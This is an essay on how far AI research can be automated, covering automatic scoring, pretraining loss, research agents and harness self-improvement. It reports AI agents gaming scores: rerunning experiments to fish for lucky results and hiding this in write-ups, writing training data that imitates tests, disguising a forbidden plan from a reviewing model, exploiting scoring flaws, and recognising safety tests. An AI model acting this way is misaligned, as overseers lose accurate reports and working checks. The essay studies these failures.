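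The labels are guesses, as Erdil and Barnett say, and some look generous. They counted conferring with health departments and companies about safety standards as pure abstract reasoning, though elsewhere they treat coordinating with other people as more than that. The GPT-4.5 exercise depends on a language model's assessment of each task. For machine learning, most of the work that needs physical presence would drop out, and the important boundary would be between reasoning and computer use. Both exercises also rely on vague occupational task lists, a problem that led Denain, Kwon and Ho to write a new list a year later.

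The rest of Denain, Kwon and Ho's argument carries over much better because it doesn't depend on laboratory work. They contrast fine-tuning a small language model, the sort of task that appears in benchmarks, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automating AI research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the word "messy" for tasks that have vague specifications, depend on a lot of context, involve other people or changing systems, or have results that are hard to measure. Owen's interviewees had already listed open-ended planning and long contexts among their obstacles. So AI research needs agency and coherence over long projects, even though it doesn't need manual work.

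It's less clear that other jobs would therefore be automated first. That follows only if an AI system has to acquire general agency, and a system might instead learn to manage long machine learning projects without being able to manage a hotel. AI companies also have reasons to start with their own work. Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argues that every serious company is trying to automate AI research, and that other jobs matter to them mainly as a way to raise or earn money. He lists several useful targets, including turning loose instructions into code, running experiments and fixing minor faults, looking for suspicious logic, and flagging runs that go wrong. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and companies can generate plenty of scored practice examples for them. Since staff do the work by typing, companies can also record them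 and train models to imitate them.

Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* quotes both Erdil and Tom Davidson of Forethought. Erdil worries that a model can't reason its way to the details of the real world and has to see them. Davidson replies that in AI research the same company builds the models and produces the data they need (mainly examples of people doing AI research), whereas a hospital doesn't do both.

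AI coding ability has advanced faster since 2025 than Erdil expected. He told Transformer that models were "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering on their own. By May 2026, according to Import AI, the best models could do tasks that take a person about 12 hours. AI also became capable at coding before most office work. In 2025, Paleka judged that coding agents were basically the only competent agents on the market. None of this refutes the claim about full automation, since a system that can do 12-hour coding tasks may still be unable to run a six-month research programme.

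### The parts that look least narrow

Paleka warns that any list of tasks leaves out much of a large research project, the "dark matter" that doesn't fit neatly into any category. He thinks the central difficulty is taste and coming up with ideas, because nobody really knows how to train for them. Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. A company could in principle reward a model for ideas that turn out well, but the results arrive long after the ideas, and there are few of them to learn from. A doctoral student whom Severin Field interviewed said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

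Taste is probably the hardest part of the job to automate, but it could still be a narrow skill. Aschenbrenner's senior researcher could predict the intern's results because of years spent experimenting on models, which would not help in predicting the result of a drug trial. If taste in machine learning comes mainly from experience of machine learning, a narrow system could have it. Breadth might matter more for the rare idea that comes from another field, but the interviews don't show how often AI research depends on such ideas. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for proposing experiments or setting research direction when they wrote, though tests of research taste appeared later in 2026.

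Judging what users need is a better candidate for a broad skill. To improve a model that advises patients or drafts contracts, a developer has to know what patients and lawyers find useful. One researcher at a leading company told Field that such companies have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI", and expected them to sell their models to outsiders who know those fields. During an intelligence explosion, though, the most important users of each new model would be the systems doing the research. They would know what they needed, just as programmers are good at judging programming tools. Not knowing what patients need wouldn't hold back their research, but it would matter if someone wanted to use them as doctors.

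The same split applies to the design of training tasks. An employee of a leading company told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. A system that knows coding or machine learning can write exercises in those subjects and recognise good answers. For law or medicine, it needs people or data to distinguish, for example, a sound legal argument from a merely plausible one. It could hire lawyers, as companies do now, but then the work would go at the lawyers' pace.

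Two of Owen's eight interviewees spent more of their time managing than doing research themselves. Much of the work of coordinating people would change or disappear if the colleagues were AI systems. Aschenbrenner points out that a company could teach one automated researcher how things work and then copy it, and that the copies could share what they know. The systems would still have to divide up the work and the chips, but they wouldn't need to understand office politics. Someone would still have to deal with the outside world. Toner and colleagues list raising money, hiring, and buying or renting hardware among the functions that surround the core research. Human researchers mostly leave these to other staff, and a narrow AI researcher could do the same, though it would have to wait for them.

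### How far the experts disagree

The Georgetown workshop, a closed meeting in July 2025, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. Some imagined AI taking over an ever larger share of the work, with each gain speeding up the next, so that a 20 per cent boost to productivity grows to tenfold and then a thousandfold. Others expected AI to take over just as much of the work, but thought the improvements would become too small to sustain the process. A third possibility was that people would still do a few tasks, and these would hold back all the rest. A fourth was that researchers would keep finding that further progress needed some new kind of work that AI couldn't yet do.

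The last possibility would make it hard to measure automation with a fixed list of tasks. AI could reach the top rating on every item while people were still busy with tasks that weren't on the list.

The participants agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was. They also disagreed about what a system that automated AI research could do in other fields. Some thought it self-evident that such a system would be good at many other things, while others thought that each new field would need costly efforts to gather data and adapt the system. Toner and colleagues doubted that new evidence would settle the matter in advance, because each side could explain away whatever it saw. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for instance, one side could blame a lack of general intelligence and the other a shortage of good software tools.

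*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including current and former staff of the leading companies and nine academics. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which models get very good at coding and then, with some further work, at AI research. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome.

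The camps overlapped. One professor described research as a huge search through the settings that affect a model, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. A doctoral student thought that current language models couldn't produce ideas that change a field. By Field's later count, 12 of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected existing trends to continue until AI matched human researchers, and 16 of the 25 doubted at some point that the improvements would be self-reinforcing. Only two clearly rejected the possibility.

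These numbers cover only the people who agreed to talk. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, finding some through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and others through personal connections and referrals, so the sample probably includes few people who dismiss the subject. Interviewees suggested several reasons for the gap between companies and universities. They said people who believe in the technology are more likely to join companies, which also want to impress investors, while academics work in a culture that rewards criticism and haven't seen progress from the inside.

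Optimists and sceptics largely agreed about what is difficult for AI. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that AI systems can easily produce many ideas and that the hard part is telling good ones from bad, so they considered the usual focus on missing creativity misplaced.

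## Which research results can be checked automatically

Good ideas are much easier to tell from bad ones when a computer can check them. Suppose an engineer rewrites a piece of training code. A computer can check in minutes whether the new version gives the same output in less time. A system that proposed a thousand rewrites and kept the fastest correct one would make progress even if nearly all its ideas were bad, and it wouldn't need to know about anything except code. Its developers could also reward it for the rewrites that worked, so that it would learn to propose better ones.

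The main reason to think AI research is unusually narrow is that much of it seems to consist of checkable tasks, which a computer can score quickly, cheaply and reliably without an expert's opinion. The researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that AI systems have surpassed people by the most when they dealt with only one domain. His example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing Go, a game whose rules determine who has won.

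Lambert doesn't think AI research is like Go, because only some of its results can be checked as simply as who won a game. A program's speed can be, and so can a language model's loss on held-out text, which measures how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data. Benchmark scores are nearly as quick to get, but a model can do well on a fixed set of problems without being much use on others. Researchers can settle whether an improvement found on a small network also works on a large one, but that may take an expensive training run. No score measures whether a question was worth asking. Researchers have to wait and see what comes of it, and they may still disagree.

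### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses a language model to search for better programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts, a generator that writes programs and an evaluator that scores them. The user explains the problem in ordinary language and supplies a simple first program and, usually, the scoring code. The language model reads some of the better programs found so far and writes altered versions. AlphaEvolve compiles and runs each new version and keeps only the correct, high-scoring ones for the next round.

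If the system kept only the few highest-scoring programs, they would soon all be variations on one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to avoid this. One is to keep several separate populations of programs, called islands. The other is to keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even when a program of another type scores higher.

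Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve its data-centre scheduling, circuit design, compiler-generated code and routines for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), according to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one matrix routine 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its programs, so it slightly sped up the training of the kind of model it relies on.

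One per cent is a small gain. Judging by the two figures, the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved only about 5 per cent. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent, and the engineers would have to keep finding new routines worth speeding up.

Other groups soon built systems similar to AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems, so the method doesn't depend on Google's private software. In 2026 engineers applied AlphaEvolve to encryption code that runs on Google's TPU chips.

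People still have to decide what AlphaEvolve should look for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used it for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. They often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing its early answers. Running time is an easier target because engineers already know they want to reduce it. AlphaEvolve is also weaker evidence for narrow systems than it looks, because a general model proposes the programs, even though the search itself may not need broad knowledge.

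### Pretraining loss

Researchers calculate the loss, or log-perplexity, by running the network on the held-out text and recording the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next. They take the logarithm of each probability, reverse its sign and average the results. A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the network typically gives the right fragment a probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

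An AI system can lower a language model's loss without knowing anything about the subjects in the text. If a new network architecture predicts medical articles better, the loss falls, and no doctor has to review the model's output. Loss gives a system that excels only at AI research a clearer way to build a model more knowledgeable than itself than any other score in the field.

The held-out text has to stay private, or it may end up in the training data. The team that built GPT-4.5 therefore tested it on private code rather than public benchmarks, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He believes that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a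 very large body of text.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks that fundamental advances in pretraining could come in an avalanche as soon as 2027, as they have in mathematics.

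METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, then looked at how fast the loss had fallen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown instead. If the faster rate continued, a model with a loss of 0.76 would be followed within about six months by one in Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70.

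There is a more ordinary explanation for this, so it doesn't show that AI has begun to speed up its own development. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the LessWrong forum, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of existing ideas, and then used computing power that it hadn't been able to use before. gw isn't certain of this explanation but thinks METR should have included it. The backlog would eventually run out, so the losses of OpenAI's 2027 models should help to show whether gw is right.

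The measurements are also open to doubt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into fragments that affects the average. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

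Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the models improved greatly. The progress came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, or training with rewards. A system that only lowered the loss would have missed one of the largest gains of those years.

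In 2026, loss has improved abruptly while broader measures have kept to their earlier trend. As a possible explanation, METR's researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent curve for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more cautious about Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits partly in terms of loss, since loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries such a limit would push companies to get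 more out of reinforcement learning instead.

Even within pretraining, loss isn't a fair score for comparing training data. A network trained on text that resembles the test will predict the test better, so loss can't easily show which of two collections of text is better overall. Patel and Han (2026) had this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which combined the published training methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They had to use ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which made their results noisier. They found that better data had cut the computation needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better models and training methods only 3.7-fold. Their experiments were small, but if the pattern holds at full scale, most pretraining progress has come from data, where loss works least well as a score.

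### What a good score can hide

Companies test their improvements on benchmarks because no other test is as quick. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) calls the company's process for developing models a "hill-climbing machine". In hill climbing, a system makes a change, keeps it if the score goes up, and repeats. This works well if a higher score always means a better model.

Higher benchmark scores might not reflect general improvement, partly because companies treat benchmarks as targets. Lambert says that laboratories can't train on the test questions, but they do pay for new training data that is almost identical. Rapid progress on a benchmark then shows that researchers worked on it, not that models got better at everything. *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed's essay on self-building systems, extends this worry to self-improvement as a whole. Similarity between training data and tests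 can also raise scores when nobody intends it. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that models score higher on many standard benchmarks when the words in their training text are distributed more like the words in the test.

Code is a useful case because computers can check it easily. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real faults from open-source software projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies the project's automatic tests. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that the people who maintain such projects would reject roughly half of the test-passing repairs by recent AI agents. They might object that a change is hard to read or breaks something the tests don't cover.

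Measuring useful work by whether code passes the tests would overestimate it about twofold. METR's conclusion was limited to agents that received no further prompting or human feedback. The agents might have produced acceptable code if someone had told them what was wrong with it, as often happens with human programmers. But the process would then depend on the maintainer's opinion again, and the task could no longer be checked in the way that makes a fast search possible.

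Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its general capability index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. METR's researchers had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model could therefore score well on a safety test because it recognised the test, and still behave badly in real use.

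### From small experiments to large models

To judge which small-scale gains will carry over to a large model, researchers often train a series of networks of increasing size and extrapolate from the results. This replaces some of the judgement with measurement, but whether the gains carry over remains uncertain until somebody pays to train the large model.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of loss as quickly as possible. Its results are almost perfectly checkable, and both people and AI agents have contributed improvements. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* warns against drawing strong conclusions from these improvements. The network has 124 million weights and trains on eight chips, and what works there may not work at the scale of leading companies' models. The public record also leaves out the ideas that failed,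 and an agent may have found its idea in its training data.

A narrow researcher could raise its score quickly in such a contest and still find very little that a leading company could use. It could learn which gains carry over to large runs only as fast as those runs finish.

### Ten failures that computers can measure

Anthropic tried automatic scoring on research into making AI systems behave well, a subject that seems to call for judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults that already had tests, including deception, flattery, inventing facts and giving in to tricks that draw out harmful answers. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model.

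Each agent would read a survey of earlier work, propose a method, write it up and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents shared their findings and tried again for up to 48 hours. Each score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33 per cent.

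The agents improved their scores on all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the results didn't generalise when the agents had only one test to optimise for.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the faults. The participants had up to eight hours to propose a method, which the team then carried out. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human method, after about six hours of searching on average.

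The contest was unequal, as the paper says. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could test their ideas and adjust. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each fault, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. The strongest researchers at leading companies might also have done better than the volunteers.

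A second comparison doesn't have these problems, so it is more informative. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose the direction of another 30. Starting from a human idea made no difference to the results. When each attempt takes half an hour on one chip, a system that can make 150 attempts doesn't need a good first guess. Research taste matters much more when each attempt occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and this study doesn't show how well the agents would do in that case.

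The authors expect the same difficulty in their own field. Some serious faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so measuring them would take many long runs. They worry that safety research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. As one remedy, they suggest training a model to predict which experiments will work, which amounts to training research taste.

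They also ran one test that comes closer to recursive improvement. The somewhat less capable Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples to correct all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of its behaviour, against 72 per cent for the released version, which had gone through the company's full training. The result is notable, but the audit covered only those ten faults, and the aim was to improve the model's behaviour, not its ability.

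A system that works for a score may cheat to raise it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that chance might raise its score. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying especially hard to avoid detection.

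### Proposals that only people can judge

Much safety research can't be checked automatically. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Even AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but wrong case that a new model is safe. Researchers might not discover the mistake, whereas they would know if an experiment had failed.

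Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had to use people's opinions as the answer key when they measured this kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to rate them. After the researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals on which people had strong opinions. They estimate that a person would agree with the key about 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

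This study and Chen and colleagues' are both Anthropic safety research from August 2026. The agents did well when they could try a method and see a numerical result, but the models were bad at predicting which of two proposals was better. On 92 pairs, though, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a score of 60 per cent is only just distinguishable from guessing.

The test measures agreement with a group of people, so a model could score lower because its judgement is better. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even if these objections are wrong, an answer key that the experts themselves match only 77 per cent of the time is a poor target for training.

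Another approach is to compare AI proposals with later research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature of four fields up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models found the right topics and general methods but rarely the specific approaches that researchers later used. Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which suggests that the mismatches weren't a sign of originality.

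A model that can't generate good proposals might still save compute by rejecting bad ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested this on machine-learning proposals that experts had rated. With an ordinary prompt, one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, recognised 92 per cent of the sound proposals but only 37 per cent of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 92 per cent of the unsound proposals but only 30 per cent of the sound ones. The harsher prompt mostly made the model more likely to reject proposals, sound or unsound.

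Researchers have also tried to train models to anticipate later research. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) describes a score for how closely a proposal matches later papers, and a small model trained to raise that score. In 120 pairs of proposals, expert graduate students tended to prefer those from the trained model to those from models that had only been prompted. However, the three judges were rarely unanimous, and 18 of the 60 comparisons with human-derived proposals ended in a tie on how exciting the proposals were. The score also takes a long time to build because the later papers must be published first, and it rewards a system for predicting what researchers will do, whether or not they choose well.

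## What AI research agents have achieved

In 2026, several groups had AI agents carry out research ideas the agents had proposed, and compared the results with those of human researchers. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, start an experiment, read the output and decide what to try next.

In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, working from what The Decoder described as a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card doesn't mention Sol's contribution. Sol presumably applied known methods, but an intelligence explosion would also require repeatedly discovering new ones.

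### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI gave Sol that harder job in a test called InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The test is based on a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got a strong older method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), but no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, build it, analyse the results and repeat until they succeeded or gave up. Epoch AI then measured how much of SDPO's gain over the older method they had matched.

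On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal running times the part that followed the rules achieved only 15 per cent. Sol seems to have copied even that from earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique was no use, and the full version of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) puts its share of the gain at 2 per cent.

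Both models wrote up their work as though it had succeeded. When they stopped making progress, they reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results; Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Anthropic's alignment agents sometimes did the same, but here the reruns produced much of the apparent result. This is also a practical problem, because if each system in a series built its successor on lucky runs, noise would accumulate and somebody would have to check every step.

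The newer models did better, but they are harder to assess. By the time Epoch AI finished its report, the companies had released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Its score is therefore not evidence of whether it could have invented the method, and comparing it with Sol's gives little evidence of how fast models are getting better at inventing things.

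These results do, however, test how well the agents can carry out an idea. Astra fell short of the original paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 couldn't match the published score even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. A good doctoral student with the paper and enough chips would expect to get close, since the paper explains what to do. The agents lacked practical machine learning skills here, such as working out why an experiment failed when the idea behind it is sound.

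There are two reasons to be cautious about the low scores. First, the agents were compared with a human method that worked well enough to publish. Most ideas for new training methods fail, so a typical researcher with the same brief and 3,000 GPU-hours might also have achieved very little. Second, Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities on frontier AI research. If Epoch AI tested the limited version, the model's 2 per cent score reflects Anthropic's precautions more than what it could do without them. This second reason doesn't apply to Sol's result.

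### Six days on an open question

SDPO came with a number to beat, but Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents would do without one. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made them public. An agent received each paper's central question, and the researchers who wrote the paper graded the agent's work. Because the papers weren't public, the answers could not have leaked into the training data, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

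One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far a developer can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model that works on tables has drifted from the data the model was built for. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional credits for chips and full internet access. They could send drafts to a separate reviewing agent and to outside AI reviewing tools.

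The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the literature reviews impressed them, and they found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. They needed human help only with a bug in the software around the model and with the paper's deadline and readability. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

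The agents started with good hypotheses but went wrong in the work that followed. They tested their most ambitious ideas first, on tiny data sets that they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped them when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper saying so. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal was possible.

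The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in as many as fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both exceeded the conference's page limit, which they had been told about.

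Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, in case their set-up had caused the problems. Sol found a real data set this time, but otherwise made most of the same mistakes. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

The agents couldn't tell an idea that doesn't work from one that had been badly tested, and they didn't notice that they had time to start over. These failures don't seem to come from a lack of knowledge about machine learning, and certainly not from a lack of knowledge about medicine or law. The missing skills are useful in almost any long project, and there is some evidence that the weakness isn't limited to research. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times, keeping notes, and didn't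 get any better at it. But a similar agent had earlier built and released an iPhone app by itself, so length alone isn't the problem. Agents struggle when nobody has said what a finished job looks like. The coauthors disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting locked into an early belief.

Two papers is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have led one to make its sweeping negative claim. Some of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Still, the papers were bad enough that a more sympathetic grader would probably have rejected them too. A more serious caveat is that nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on research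 like this. If most of it comes from improving well-defined metrics, the agents' failure matters less.

### Agents that rewrite agents

AI research is recursive only if it improves the AI doing the research. The company Weco AI has made the most direct attempt at this, by making a research agent's own code the subject of the research.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that tries to improve the harness, the program around a language model that decides what the model sees, which of its attempts to build on and when to check them. The models themselves stay the same. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed sum of money and tries to improve a piece of code for a task, such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle. In the outer loop, another agent reads the inner agent's code and results and proposes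 a rewrite. The rewritten agent then does all the same tasks. If it scores higher on data that it couldn't see while working, it replaces the old agent and becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

Over eight days, seven of 99 proposed rewrites improved the agent, raising its score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which the company's engineers had spent two years improving, scored 0.749. Two other full runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

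The changes were sensible. The original agent always built on its best attempt so far and reread its whole history at every step. The final version keeps several strategies going at once, switches strategy on its best attempt every five steps, and reads a short summary, which makes its prompts about fifty times shorter on some tasks. Shorter prompts allow more attempts within a fixed budget. One new rule was meant to guard against lucky scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it, they found that it had never changed a decision.

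The agent also matched or beat the commercial agent on all four tests that had played no part in choosing the rewrites, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the training tasks. On a separate set of tasks, it exploited flaws in the scoring 32 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the agent it started from, although nobody had chosen the rewrites to reduce this behaviour.

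The gains in the main run couldn't have compounded, because Weco's commercial agent did all the rewriting and was not itself improved. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, says that recursive self-improvement requires each successor in the whole line of systems to make comparable further improvements with less work. A better agent meets this criterion only if it is also better at producing agents.

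Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they called the ignition test. They had the agent that the main run had reached by its 47th step rewrite a copy of itself, and in parallel runs they had the commercial agent rewrite the same copy. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the commercial one. The self-improved agent reached its final range in about 20 steps, against about 40 for the commercial one, which would be an important difference if it were real. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and both loops were noisy, and they say a proper test would cost too much.

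The results are also weak evidence that a harness can improve a given model's results only up to a point. The main run ended at 0.778, and both sets of later runs ended close to that on average. Five of the seven improvements came in the first 47 steps and two in the remaining 52. If there is such a limit, the system would have to improve the model as well to keep going, and a single training run for a large model costs far more than another rewrite of the harness.

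A smaller experiment by Kirgis and colleagues helps explain why AIDE² worked. After their pilot runs, they asked Fable 5 to improve their agent's harness by reading the logs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them addressed the real problems. AIDE² also produced mostly bad rewrites, but it used hidden scores to reject them. So the outer loop could work with a fair test and many tries, even if the agent's judgement was poor.

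### The pace at Anthropic

Researchers at AI companies can give agents the parts of their work that agents do well and keep the rest. If that speeds up the next model, part of the feedback loop already exists. The best outside evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR had unusual access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

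METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

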